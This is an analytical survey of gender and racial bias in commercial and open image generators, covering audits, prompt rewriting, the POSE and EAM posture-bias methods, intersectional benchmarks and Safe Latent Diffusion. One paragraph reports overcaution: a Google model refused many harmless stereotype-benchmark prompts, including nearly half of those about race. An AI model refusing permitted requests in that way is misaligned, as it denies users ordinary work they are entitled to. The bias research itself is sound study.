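OpenAI published no such figures for its 2026 image models, but outside researchers have tested some of them. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, tested the versions of GPT Image 1.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image available in late January 2026, giving each model four prompts for a photorealistic person 400 times. Entezami, Lan and Endres (2026), in *Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education*, took 25 prompts from university course material and generated ten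 images for each with GPT Image 2 and Imagen 4. The dataset paper *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) reports 134 Midjourney images covering 67 occupations. The table leaves out the group pictures from the software engineering test.

| Model | Prompts | Men | White or light-skinned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 1.5 | "A person" and three similar prompts | 70.6% | 96.9% White |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | The same four prompts | 6.3% | 95.9% White |
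| GPT Image 2 | Software engineering | 93% | 84% light-skinned |
| Imagen 4 | Software engineering | 76% | 95% light-skinned |
| Midjourney | Occupations | 73.9% | not reported |

The rows measure different things, so they don't rank the models. They show that large skews remain in recent commercial systems and that gender can be skewed in either direction. Balestri suggests that Google may have overcorrected for a male bias in its data, but had no access to the training data or settings that could confirm this.

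Prompt wording mattered as much as it had for Stable Diffusion. With GPT Image 1.5, the share of men was 99.2 percent for "a human being", 92.0 percent for "an individual", 63.7 percent for "a person" and 27.5 percent for "someone". With Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the share never exceeded 13.5 percent. In the Midjourney test, men appeared in 82.1 percent of the images when the prompt named the occupation and 65.7 percent when it described the role.

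The difference between individuals and groups also persists. Entezami and colleagues counted 240 men and 212 women in GPT Image 2's group pictures, but 125 men and 9 women in its pictures of one person. For comparison, about 74 percent of US computer science bachelor's students are men. One plausible reason for the difference is that a system can balance a group within a single picture, but can balance individuals only across many requests. If it handles each request separately, it may keep generating the most likely person.

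*A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) compared images from Imagen 4 Fast and two open models with US census figures. The study used 50 occupations, 50 places and 50 surnames, with 100 images for each. Imagen 4 Fast overrepresented White people by 20 percent for the occupations. It underrepresented Black people whenever their census share was above 5 percent. From about 15,000 requests to the model, a classifier labelled only 172 images as showing Black people. The classifier often confused Hispanic faces with White ones, but that would not explain why it found so few Black people.

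Google's image models still refuse many harmless requests. Nano Banana 2, a later Google model, returned no image for 21.2 percent of the prompts in *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a test of stereotypes, and for 44.0 percent of those about race. One refused prompt concerned the social and cultural outlook of Persian people. GPT Image 2 returned no image for 0.3 percent of the prompts. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use because the prompts focus on sensitive subjects. The refusals also complicate comparisons of bias, because Nano Banana 2's score covers only the prompts it accepted.

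### Data, model or rewriting

When a new version of a commercial generator looks fairer, outsiders usually can't tell why. Suppose the old version drew 80 percent men and the new one draws 65. The company may have trained an image model that draws 65 percent men by itself. Or the image model may still draw 80 percent men, while a language model adds evenly split genders to half the requests:

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.65

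The pictures would have the same gender split in both cases, but the second correction would disappear for anyone who used the image model without the language model. OpenAI warned that DALL·E 3 could give different results in ChatGPT and through its API, where some of the safeguards differed, so an audit of one may not apply to the other.

Companies also change several parts of a generator at once. DALL·E 3 had a new rewriting system and looser data filters than DALL·E 2. For GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced the separate diffusion model with image generation built into ChatGPT's own model, which makes it harder to separate rewriting from image generation. ChatGPT Images 2.0 has a thinking mode that, according to OpenAI, develops a basic prompt before producing the final image. *OpenAI's new image model reasons before it draws*, in The Next Web, reports that OpenAI would not say whether that system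 uses diffusion.

Researchers can fix the random seeds and settings of an open model, but often have to use a closed one as the company delivers it, as happened in the audit of 27 systems in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026). Comparing open and closed models therefore doesn't isolate the effect of prompt rewriting. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) found 68.5 percent men for OpenAI's GPT-image-1 and 84.5 percent for four versions of Stable Diffusion on the same five occupations. The 68.5 percent figure contains an error, since 68.5 percent of the 100 images they generated is not a whole number. Even if the gap is real, it could come from data, architecture or hidden changes to the prompt.

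To separate the effects of prompt rewriting and training data, someone would have to run the same image model with and without rewriting, then keep the rewriting fixed and change the training data. The companies could easily do both. Outsiders could do the first test if the services let them turn rewriting off.

### The dispute over defaults

Supporters of broader defaults argue that leaving a prompt unchanged is not neutral, because the training data then determines who appears. The audits give this argument considerable force, since two leading models almost always produce someone White when a user asks only for a person. On OpenAI's developer forum, a contributor to *Why is Dalle3 API prompt re-write is overly focused on ethnicity?* argued that training data is not multicultural enough and that the prompt has to compensate. The thread also included the argument that constantly depicting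 doctors as White men had helped keep other people out of the profession.

The thread's title is the opposite complaint, that the system adds details nobody requested. OpenAI concedes that rewriting can alter a prompt's meaning, introduce its own biases and conflict with a user's preferences. Critics of Gemini objected to its treatment of history and of white people in particular. Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* reported that Gemini's pictures often downplayed or ignored white people.

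Despite the dispute over Gemini, Google and OpenAI both accept that some historical prompts should not produce a range of people. OpenAI tests this with prompts such as "The founding fathers". The images had the expected attributes 92 percent of the time for DALL·E 3 and 97 percent for GPT-4o. A system that never varied the people it drew could also score well, so these scores mean little without results for neutral prompts. GPT-4o did better than DALL·E 3 on both kinds of prompt, which suggests that historical accuracy and variety need not conflict. But the individuals it drew for neutral prompts were still mostly men, so the results don't show that a system can achieve full balance without historical errors.

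Fidelity to the request gives less guidance when the request is neutral and set in the present. A lawyer of any ethnicity satisfies a request for "a lawyer", so someone has to choose the mix. Mucher and colleagues point out that about 5 percent of US lawyers are Black, and ask whether a generator should match that figure or show a more equal future. They leave the choice to schools and other institutions, partly for legal reasons. The US Supreme Court has called racial balancing "patently unconstitutional", and a public body that required an AI company to meet racial targets might also be compelling the company's speech. These legal concerns apply more to government requirements than to a company's choice of its own defaults.

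OpenAI says there is no single correct balance and its choices may not match the population of any region. It wants neutral prompts to eventually produce results suited to the user's location. That would answer the objection that one country's demographics shouldn't determine who appears in everyone's images, but OpenAI would still have to decide whether the results should reflect the existing local workforce or correct its imbalances.

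## What remains biased when the group counts are balanced

Counting the people in each group shows only whether an image generator produces the mix its company chose. It can't detect depiction bias, such as showing men at work and women smiling at the camera. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) provides evidence of this bias in 602 pictures of occupations from the commercial systems DALL·E 3 and Ideogram, where 72.9 percent of the women were smiling, compared with 29.5 percent of the men. But only 192 of the pictures showed women, and if those were mostly of jobs in which men would smile too, occupation could explain part of the gap.

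### The same job with one word changed

Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Strike a POSE Auditing and Undoing Gender Depiction Bias in Text-to-Image Generation*, avoided this problem by requesting both genders for every job. Their prompts asked for a realistic photograph of a man or a woman working in one of 20 occupations, from electrician (2.9 percent women in the US) to hairdresser (92.1 percent). Both pictures in a pair started from the same random noise, so only the gender word differed. The audit method, called POSE, then works as follows:

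1. A vision-language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, describes each picture under eight headings: activity, gaze, expression, body, framing, attire, grooming and objects. Its instructions tell it to write "the person" and never to infer gender, age or status.
2. The program groups similar phrases into between 533 and 599 concepts per generator, such as "holding a tool". It fixes this list before anyone compares men with women.
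3. Gemini looks at every picture again and answers yes or no for each concept.
4. The program subtracts the man's answers from the woman's within each pair and averages the differences.

Activity, gaze, posture, framing and objects count as structure, while expression, clothing and jewellery count as presentation. Hair length, facial hair and make-up don't count as bias, because they show the gender the user requested.

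Women and men may also look different in pictures that have nothing to do with work. POSE therefore splits the difference for an occupation p into two parts:

β_p = β_∅ + (β_p − β_∅)

β_∅ is the difference when the prompt names no occupation, and the part in brackets is what the role adds. If female chefs smile 30 percentage points more often than male chefs, and women smile 20 points more often than men in portraits with no named occupation, then 20 of the 30 points are gender-only and 10 are role-specific.

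All four generators tested showed women performing a task or looking down at their work less often than men, and idle or posing more often. Men more often had the tools of the job, such as a hose, a mop or a gavel, as well as watches and glasses that the prompts didn't mention. PixArt-Σ showed the man doing the work in 18 of the 20 occupations.

Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that naming the role creates the posture gap, since plain portraits did not have it. For activity, this is true almost by definition, because a plain portrait contains no task. They note that the gaps in working and posing are zero in plain portraits by construction. Head tilt is better evidence, because a gap could have appeared in plain portraits but appeared only when the prompt named a job.

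POSE scores how far each picture leans towards the generator's usual depiction of women, which it estimates from the other 19 occupations. It then summarises the gap as the average difference within pairs divided by the standard deviation of those differences. On structure, the scores were 0.42 for Stable Diffusion 2.0, 0.61 for version 3.5, 0.56 for FLUX.1 and 0.83 for PixArt-Σ. If the differences follow a bell curve, the woman's picture is the more stereotypically female one in about 66 percent of pairs at a score of 0.42 and 80 percent at 0.83.

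The average gap had the same direction in every occupation for every generator, although it was statistically clear in only 12 to 19 of the 20 occupations, depending on the generator. It tended to be larger in occupations where women make up less of the workforce. The ranking of occupations by gap size varied between generators, with rank correlations of only 0.04 to 0.45, so an audit of one generator is a poor guide to another. Women also looked younger than men in 79 of the 80 combinations of occupation and generator, by an average of 1.8 to 9.1 years depending on the generator.

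No human annotators checked these labels. A second model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, answered the same questions about 800 pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5. Both models labeled women as performing a task less often than men, but the gap was 19 points in Claude's answers and 6 in Gemini's, so the direction of the bias is much more certain than its size.

### Fair Diffusion can reverse the stereotype

Fair Diffusion steers images towards some phrases and away from others, so it can target posture as well as gender. For each occupation, Chakraborty and colleagues gave it the two concepts most typical of the men and the two most typical of the women, and used it to steer images of each gender away from that gender's stereotype.

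| Generator | Structural score, before | Structural score, after | Role-specific gap left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 0.42 | 0.02 | 129% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 71% |
| FLUX.1 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 105% |
| PixArt-Σ | 0.83 | 0.39 | 88% |

The last column adds up the sizes of the role-specific gaps and ignores their direction. Suppose men hold the tool 20 percentage points more often than women and also look at the work 20 points more often. If a method leaves the tool gap unchanged but reverses the other, so that women look at the work 20 points more often than men, the two gaps cancel in the structural score, but their total size is still 100 percent of what it was.

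This is roughly what happened with Stable Diffusion 2.0. In one pair of janitors, the woman mopped while the man stood by. The number of statistically significant structural gaps rose from 51 to 189, so chance is unlikely to explain the 129 percent figure. The comparison is a little unfair to Fair Diffusion, which was built to change who appears. Chakraborty and colleagues also had to adapt its settings for the other three generators, and better tuning might improve its results.

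### Layout forms in the first steps

Posture is hard to correct late in sampling because the overall shape of the image is already settled. Photographs have much more contrast in their broad shapes than in their fine detail, so when training adds random noise to both, the detail disappears first and the broad shapes survive until near the end. *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (2024) gives this as the reason that generation, which reverses the process, settles the overall shape before the details. *Cloud Diffusion Part 1* (2025) adds that the details then have to fit the shapes already in place. Once a chef's arms are crossed, for example, the later steps can't easily put a knife in her hand.

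*Colored Noise Diffusion Sampling* (2026) measures this by splitting a picture into frequency bands, from broad shapes (low) to fine detail (high). The progress of band f at step t is

γ(f, t) = 1 − |X_0(f) − X_pred(f, t)|² / |X_0(f)|²

where X_0 is the finished picture and X_pred is the model's prediction of it at that step. A value of 1 means that the band has reached its final form. The low bands got there early, and the highest only at the very end.

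Chakraborty and colleagues tracked the difference in layout between the man's picture and the woman's. The difference reached 80 percent of its final size after 11 or 12 percent of the generation steps in three generators and after 25 percent in PixArt-Σ. The requested gender became recognisable in 90 percent of the predictions after 11 to 35 percent of the steps. In the tests of LightFair, gender was still almost invisible after 30 percent of the process, possibly because those prompts didn't specify one.

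The team then let a prompt for one gender guide the early steps and a prompt for the other guide the rest. The final picture kept 57 to 81 percent of the first layout. But the gender requested for the later steps appeared in only 50 percent of FLUX.1's pictures, 71 percent of Stable Diffusion 2.0's and 81 percent of Stable Diffusion 3.5's. Only PixArt-Σ always produced it. Starting a picture of a woman from a man's layout can give her the man's posture, but the model may also produce a man instead.

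### Averaging the predictions for man and woman

The proposed remedy, Early Attribute Marginalization (EAM), follows neither gender at the start. For the first K steps it averages the two guided predictions, and after that it uses the requested one:

v_i = ½ · [v(x_i, man) + v(x_i, woman)]  for i ≤ K

v_i = v(x_i, requested gender)  for i > K

Here x_i is the noisy picture at step i. In the ideal case, averaging the predictions favours layouts in proportion to

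√[p(layout | man) · p(layout | woman)]

so a layout has to be plausible for both. Suppose that a generator shows 80 percent of male chefs cooking and 20 percent posing, but 30 percent of female chefs cooking and 70 percent posing. The formula gives √(0.8 × 0.3) = 0.49 for cooking and √(0.2 × 0.7) = 0.37 for posing, or 57 and 43 percent after scaling them to add up to 100. Both genders then cook equally often, the women more than before and the men less.

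The switch comes after 21 to 40 percent of the steps, depending on the generator. Chakraborty and colleagues looked for the latest switch point at which CLIP still recognised the requested gender about as often as before. Ordinary guidance needs two predictions per step and EAM needs three during the early steps, so a 50-step run with 20 early steps takes 120 predictions instead of 100.

| Generator | Structural score, before | Structural score, EAM | Role-specific gap left | Requested gender kept |
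|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 38% | 95.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.61 | 0.02 | 28% | 99.9% |
| FLUX.1 | 0.56 | 0.12 | 42% | 98.6% |
| PixArt-Σ | 0.83 | 0.14 | 40% | 100% |

EAM reduced the structural score by 79 to 97 percent with about 1.2 times the usual computation. But opposite gaps can cancel in that score, as they did for Fair Diffusion, so the safer figure is the 58 to 72 percent drop in the total size of the role-specific gaps. This figure may slightly understate the improvement, because random differences between pictures keep the total above zero even without bias. For Stable Diffusion 2.0, the remaining 38 percent was no more than chance would produce.

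Simpler methods worked less well than EAM. Adding an instruction to the prompt removed only 14 to 18 percent of the role-specific gap. In FLUX.1, averaging the two text embeddings instead of the two predictions closed the gap about as well as EAM, but kept the requested gender in only 84 percent of the pictures.

EAM also closes the gap partly by showing fewer men at work. Women appeared at work more often by 3.4 to 10.2 points, while men did so less often by 2.2 to 5.8. In one pair of pilots, both ended up posing. They were treated equally, but the result is probably unsuitable for a recruitment poster.

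Expressions and clothes form later, so EAM affects them less. The presentation gap started at about two to three times the structural gap and fell by only 13 to 28 percent. The age gap fell by 29 to 40 percent, and women wore jewellery slightly more often than before. EAM also changed the perceived skin tone in about half of the pairs. The share of women whose gender was unclear rose from 13 to 21 percent in Claude's labels for Stable Diffusion 3.5.

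The tests used only open models and covered one prompt template, two genders and one person per picture. EAM also needs a requested gender, so it can't correct who appears when the prompt is neutral. A service could pick the gender at random and then apply EAM, but the study did not test that combination.

### Sex, race and age together

Counting one attribute at a time can miss how attributes combine. A set of 100 people could have 50 men and 50 women, and 50 White and 50 Black people, even if every man is White and every woman is Black. *BiasIG* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested several attributes with 47,040 prompts about occupations, personal characteristics and social relations. Each of eight models generated eight pictures per prompt, and a vision-language model labelled perceived sex, race and age.

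For prompts that leave these attributes open, the benchmark compares the shares in the pictures, p, with reference shares from population or labour statistics, q:

S = ½ · [(p · q) / (‖p‖ ‖q‖) + 1]

Small differences between high scores can hide large skews. If the reference is half men and half women, a generator that draws only men still scores 85 out of 100, and one that draws 80 percent men scores 93.

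Luo and colleagues also applied three mitigations to Stable Diffusion 1.5. These include PreciseDebias, which uses a language model to rewrite the prompt, and the fine-tuning method by Shen and colleagues. The last column is based on opposite prompts, such as "rich" and "poor". The score is above 50 if a model tends to draw too many people of a group for one prompt and too few for its opposite, and below 50 if it tends to draw too many for both.

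| Mitigation | Bias score (higher is better) | Stereotype factor (50 is neutral) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.64 | 64.03 |
| Fair Diffusion | 89.18 | 58.34 |
| Fine-tuning | 92.29 | 55.92 |
| PreciseDebias | 93.44 | 57.59 |

PreciseDebias closed about half of the gap to a perfect score, and Fair Diffusion closed about a fifth. All three reduced the stereotyping without eliminating it.

The newer unmodified models were fairly balanced by sex but much less so by race. For "an attractive person", 69 percent of the people Stable Diffusion XL generated were women, 95 percent were White and all were young. The scores for the three mitigations combine sex, race and age, so they don't show whether the gains were equally uneven. That seems likely, since Balancing Act and FairImagen both left more bias by race than by gender in their own tests.

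Correcting one attribute can also make another worse. When Luo and colleagues asked a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL for a tennis player, 51 percent of the people were women. Adding a race to the prompt changed the share to 56 percent for White players, 40 percent for Black, 35 percent for East Asian and 22 percent for South Asian players. A service that rewrote the prompt to name each of these four groups equally often would balance race but lower the share of women to 38 percent, so it would have to specify gender as well.

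In *Mitigate One, Skew Another?*, Shukla, Chinchure and colleagues (2025) measured how often correcting one bias makes another worse. They used ITI-GEN, a method that adds learned tokens to the prompt, to correct Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 26 occupations. They corrected eight attributes one at a time, including gender, age, ethnicity, clothing and body type. In over 29 percent of cases, the bias in another attribute got worse.

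They also propose a way of predicting this before applying a mitigation. It generates pictures from prompts that name each group of attribute x, pools them equally, and checks what happens to attribute y:

IS_xy = w_y (before) − w_y (after balancing x)

where w_y is the distance from the target distribution, from 0 (no bias) to 1. A negative value means that balancing x makes y worse. For athletes, balancing ethnicity gave −0.40 for gender, because the South Asian athletes were mostly men. These predictions correlated at 0.65 with the side effects of ITI-GEN, which makes them useful as a warning but not a substitute for checking the results.

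The paper's mitigation method, InterMit, uses the predictions to choose which attribute to correct next, then corrects it by changing the prompt. It left an average bias of 0.33, compared with 0.52 for ITI-GEN. InterMit stops once the bias falls below 0.35, so much of the remaining bias reflects the choice of threshold. ITI-GEN was at a disadvantage in the comparison because it was not designed for more than three attributes and some tests had five.

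### Several people in one picture

If every picture shows one man and one woman, the gender counts are balanced even if the man is always the chief executive and the woman is always the assistant. In *The Male CEO and the Female Assistant*, Wan and Chang (2024) tested DALL·E 3 on pictures of two people, pairing a stereotypically male role with a stereotypically female one. More than 74 percent of the pictures showed gender stereotypes about the occupations, although DALL·E 3 had become less biased in pictures of one person. The fairly even gender split in GPT-4o's group pictures is therefore only partly reassuring, since it doesn't show what the men and women were doing.

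In BiasIG, all eight models had trouble depicting social relations even when the prompt specified who should appear. In a published example, they failed to draw an East Asian husband with a White wife but could draw a White husband with an East Asian wife. Luo and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of varied training images with several people. LAION-400M has relatively few images of men and women together, but nobody has shown that this causes the errors.

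### Objects that change the gender

Mitigations can also fail when a prompt adds detail to an occupation. In *How Bias Binds*, Li, Chang and Chen tested prompts such as "an assistant wearing a pink hat" on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using 200 pictures for each of 36 professions. SelfDisc and Balancing Act change the model's internal features, while FairQueue starts from a neutral prompt and adds the gender later. Context-bias control (CBC) is their own method. In the table, a bias of 0 means an even gender split, and a bias near 1 means almost all the pictures show one gender. A higher match score means the picture fits the prompt better.

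| Method | Bias, occupation only | Bias, with object | Match, occupation only | Match, with object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| SelfDisc | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Balancing Act | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| FairQueue | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| CBC | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

On average, SelfDisc and Balancing Act hardly worked even on plain prompts, although Li and colleagues present the problem as a failure on combined prompts. The results for individual occupations support their claim better. Balancing Act reduced the bias for chief executives to 0.04 with the plain prompt, but the bias was 0.61 when the prompt added an object. FairQueue balanced the genders in both cases, but many of its pictures no longer showed the profession.

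Objects can shift the gender balance in either direction. A scarf made pictures of assistants much more skewed, while a briefcase reduced the skew for secretaries. Green hats increased the bias for several office jobs but reduced it for farmers and guards. The text encoder may be part of the reason, since "pink" is close to "woman" in CLIP's embedding and "hat" is closer to "man".

CBC removes the gender component from the embedding c of each context word:

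c* = c − (⟨c, s⟩ / ⟨s, s⟩) · s

where s is the embedding of a gender. During sampling, it checks which gender the picture is leaning towards and adds back some of the other's component. Removing too much has odd effects. When Li and colleagues took the "woman" component out of both "an assistant" and "a pink hat", they got a picture of a hat with nobody wearing it. CBC's score of 0.04 also needs outside confirmation, because the method corrects embeddings from CLIP and CLIP then counts the men and women.

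### Searching for prompts that expose the bias

Researchers can't list every object or adjective by hand, so Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search*, had a program look for them. A language model writes a prompt word by word, with instructions not to mention gender. A classifier that reads the generator's internal features estimates how likely the resulting people are to look male, for example. The search keeps the prompts with the highest value of

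J = log P(prompt) + λ · log [average P(male | prompt, noise)]

The first term keeps the text natural, and λ sets how much weight the search gives to bias. The team tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 and two debiased versions of it. One has a text encoder fine-tuned by Shen and colleagues' method, and the other uses DiffLens, an inference-time method. The table gives the share of men for up to 100 prompts with ten pictures each.

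| Prompts | Original | Fine-tuned | DiffLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations in a fixed template | 53% | 49% | 31% |
| Written by a language model | 69% | 59% | 44% |
| Language model told to favour men subtly | 85% | 73% | 46% |
| Automated search, λ = 100 | 91% | 76% | 67% |

The original model looks balanced on the template only because the occupations it shows as mostly male offset those it shows as mostly female. The fine-tuned model is more evenly balanced on the template, but not on prompts with more description. The search clearly found something new for DiffLens, but it added little for the fine-tuned model, where 76 percent is within the margin of error of the 73 percent from a language model that simply wrote stereotyped prompts.

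These are deliberately bad cases and don't show how often ordinary users would meet them. Some of the prompts may also have given the gender away. The team removed 22 percent of the prompts found for the fine-tuned model for this reason, but a published example about a doctor still contains the word "her". The search for prompts that favour women reached only 42 percent women in the fine-tuned model, fewer than the template gave.

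Racial imbalance appeared without a search for it. On the template, 28 percent of the people the fine-tuned model drew were White, close to the target of 25 percent for each of four groups. On ordinary prompts from the language model, the share of White people rose to 48 percent, and the share of Black people fell from 23 to 13 percent.

The prompts can also help repair a model. Plitsis and colleagues continued the fine-tuning for 2,000 steps, using either the prompts they had found or more occupations. On prompts from the strongest search, the share of men was 47 percent after training on the found prompts and 71 percent after training on the occupations. The experiment was preliminary and didn't test whether the gain extends to other kinds of description.

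### Evidence from the training data

None of these studies compared the biases they found with the generators' original training images. The strongest link between data and output is still that the share of women appearing with a word in LAION-400M predicts their share in Stable Diffusion's pictures, but this concerns who appears rather than what they are doing. In an earlier study, *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025), the same team, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, used five models to generate pictures for 3,217 neutral prompts about activities, objects and settings. They found women mostly in scenes of care and men in technical or physical work, but this result also describes only the models' outputs.

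The evidence for depiction bias is indirect. The labels for LAION-400M link weapons with Middle Eastern men and beauty pageants with White women, so the dataset does depict groups differently. But nobody has counted how often it shows female chefs cooking. The POSE scores follow women's share of the US workforce, but that may differ a great deal from their share of the training images.

The evidence for colours is a little stronger. *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (2022) reports that a program could tell men's pictures from women's with some success even after the images were shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels, which leaves little except colour. Given one picture of a man and one of a woman, it would correctly tell which was which 59 percent of the time in the COCO collection and 64 percent in OpenImages, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This makes it plausible that image generators learn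 to connect colours with gender, although neither collection is the web data used to train Stable Diffusion.

Luo and colleagues argue that a shortage of pictures can't be the whole cause of racial bias, because a group that is only rare should be rare for both "rich" and "poor". This is a good argument against scarcity as the sole cause, but it doesn't show whether the association between race and wealth comes from the generator's training images or from the text encoder, which was trained on other data.

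The drop in female tennis players would be easier to trace. Researchers could repeat the test with Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose training data is public, and count the women among the South Asian tennis players in that data. If women are as rare there as in the generated images, the obvious remedy is to add pictures of them. If not, the cause is more likely to be the encoder or the sampling.

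## Filtering the data and steering the sampler, alone and together

Another way to separate the effects of data and sampling is to apply the same inference-time mitigation to models trained on different data. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2023) came close to such a test in *Safe Latent Diffusion*. Their method steers images away from sexual, violent and hateful content. They applied it to Stable Diffusion 1.4, whose training data still contained such material, and to version 2.0, whose developers had filtered out sexual images. They focused on safety, but they also tested for a depiction bias by measuring how often the model drew naked people when the prompt named a country.

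### A third prediction at every step

At each step, Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) adds a third noise prediction to the two used in classifier-free guidance. It makes this prediction with a fixed list of 20 words and phrases, such as "hate", "nudity", "blood" and "weapons". The combined prediction is

ε̃ = ε(z_t, ∅) + s · [ε(z_t, p) − ε(z_t, ∅) − γ]

γ = μ · [ε(z_t, S) − ε(z_t, ∅)]

where p is the user's prompt, S is the list, s is the guidance scale and γ is the safety term. The bracket in the second line is the direction in which the list would pull the image. Subtracting it pushes the image the other way.

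The factor μ controls where and how hard SLD pushes. It takes a separate value for each number in the latent:

μ = min(1, s_S · |ε(z_t, p) − ε(z_t, S)|) if ε(z_t, p) − ε(z_t, S) < λ, and 0 otherwise

Here s_S is the safety scale and λ is the threshold. (The paper's formula has a maximum in place of the minimum, but its text describes a cap at 1.)

Suppose that for one number in the latent, the model predicts 0.10 with the empty prompt, 0.28 with the user's prompt and 0.30 with the list. The user's prompt value minus the list value is −0.02, which is below the threshold of 0.01 and so triggers steering. A safety scale of 1,000 raises μ to its cap, so γ is 0.20, and at a guidance scale of 7.5 the combined prediction drops from 1.45 to −0.05. If the model had predicted 0.05 with the list, the difference would have been 0.23 and the combined prediction would have stayed at 1.45.

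The threshold is a rough test because it compares signed numbers, so a prediction of 0.90 with the list would also trigger steering, although it is far from the prompt's 0.28. Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models*, call SLD's rule a heuristic and derive a push proportional to P / (1 − P), where P is the estimated probability that the image shows the unwanted content. That factor is about 0.01 when P is 1 percent and 9 when P is 90 percent, so images unlikely to show the unwanted content stay almost unchanged. *When Safety Collides* (2026) criticises combining many kinds of harm into one keyword list, because this ignores how the categories interact.

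SLD has two further controls. During a warm-up period, the sampler calculates the safety term but does not apply it, which gives the picture's layout time to form. Momentum then carries over part of the earlier pushes:

γ_t = μ · [ε(z_t, S) − ε(z_t, ∅)] + s_m · ν_t

ν_(t+1) = β_m · ν_t + (1 − β_m) · γ_t

Here ν_t is a running average of past safety terms, s_m sets how much of it to add, and β_m sets how slowly it changes. Momentum builds up even during the warm-up, so SLD can still remove unwanted content that fills much of the picture when the warm-up ends.

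Schramowski and colleagues recommend four settings:

| Setting | Warm-up steps | Safety scale | Threshold | Momentum scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 15 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Medium | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.3 |
| Strong | 7 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 0.5 |
| Maximum | 0 | 5,000 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Even the strong setting does not steer the first seventh of the roughly 50 steps. The weak setting usually removes splatters of blood but may leave nudity in an oil painting. The medium setting tends to put a naked figure in a bikini, and the two stronger settings tend to put it in something more like a dress.

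### Nudity and nationality

To test for depiction bias, Schramowski and colleagues generated 100 images for each of 50 countries with the prompt "[country] body". The wording is deliberately ambiguous. It could reasonably produce a chart of average body shapes, and "u.s. american body" often did. They used a program called NudeNet to count the images with exposed genitalia.

The team also searched the English part of LAION-5B for the 100 images that CLIP placed closest to each phrase. The steered images in the table come from the strong setting.

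| Images | Japan | Average of 50 countries | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest LAION images | 90% | 22% | 4.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | over 75% | 35% | over 2.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 with SLD | 12.0% | 9.25% | 1.3 |

Japan had the highest share in both the data and the unsteered model. The lower ratio in the model does not show that training reduced the bias. The average was 35 percent, so no country's share could exceed 2.9 times the average. Also, the images nearest to a phrase are not necessarily the ones from which the model learned what to draw for it.

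Steering with SLD reduced nudity by about 74 percent on average and by 84 percent for Japan. A 74 percent cut would have left Japan at about 20 percent, so SLD made the countries more equal as well as lowering the overall level. With 100 images, the margin of error is about 6 points, so chance could explain Japan's remaining excess of 2.75 points.

The order of the countries is better evidence that some bias survived. Schramowski and colleagues ranked the countries by their share of nude images before and after steering and found a Spearman correlation of 0.52, which was statistically significant. Without ties, the formula is

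ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / [n · (n² − 1)]

where d is the number of places a country moved and n is 50. The result is 1 if the order stays the same and averages 0 if the two orders are unrelated. A value of 0.52 corresponds to a typical move of about 14 places, compared with about 20 for unrelated orders. Countries with a lot of nudity before steering therefore still tended to have more than others, though the gaps had become much smaller. When shares are low and close together, chance also shuffles the ranks, so the underlying order may have survived better than 0.52 suggests.

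A low nudity count does not rule out other sexualised depictions, because a picture of a Japanese woman posing in a bikini would still count as a success under NudeNet. SLD also has no demographic target, unlike the methods that steer towards a chosen share of men and women. If the model associates "nudity" more with women than with men, steering away from it could reduce the number of women depicted. Schramowski and colleagues did not report how many men and women appeared with and without steering.

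### The wider prompt benchmark

To test more than nudity, Schramowski and colleagues built a benchmark called Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P). They searched Lexica, a site that collects images and prompts from Stable Diffusion users, for 26 words and phrases linked to hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. A text classifier rated only 1.5 percent of the resulting 4,703 prompts as toxic, so a filter that looked for offensive words would have missed most of them.

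The team generated ten images per prompt and counted an image as inappropriate if NudeNet or a second classifier, Q16, flagged it. Q16 was trained on photographs that people in the United States had rated from immoral to praiseworthy, and it often flags harmless images. Schramowski and colleagues estimate that the false positive rate is about equal to the share of images flagged at the maximum setting, which was 9 percent.

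If the classifiers flag every inappropriate image and a fraction f of the harmless ones, the true share is

t = (r − f) / (1 − f)

where r is the share they flag. With f at 9 percent, the results for Stable Diffusion 1.4 become:

| Steering | Flagged | Estimated true share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 33% |
| Weak | 29% | 22% |
| Medium | 19% | 11% |
| Strong | 13% | 4% |
| Maximum | 9% | 0% |

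The correction makes SLD look more effective. The strong setting reduced the flagged share by two thirds, but the estimated true share by almost nine tenths. The last row is zero only because f was estimated from that row. If the false positive rate were 5 percent, about 4 percent of the images at the maximum setting would still be inappropriate. The formula also assumes that the classifiers catch every inappropriate image, which is unlikely.

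Even with steering, some prompts produce far more flagged images than average. In a random set of 25 prompts, the worst prompt is expected to produce flagged images 96 percent of the time without steering and 60 percent at the maximum setting. Some of those flags are probably false, since selecting the worst prompt also favors prompts whose images the classifier wrongly flags.

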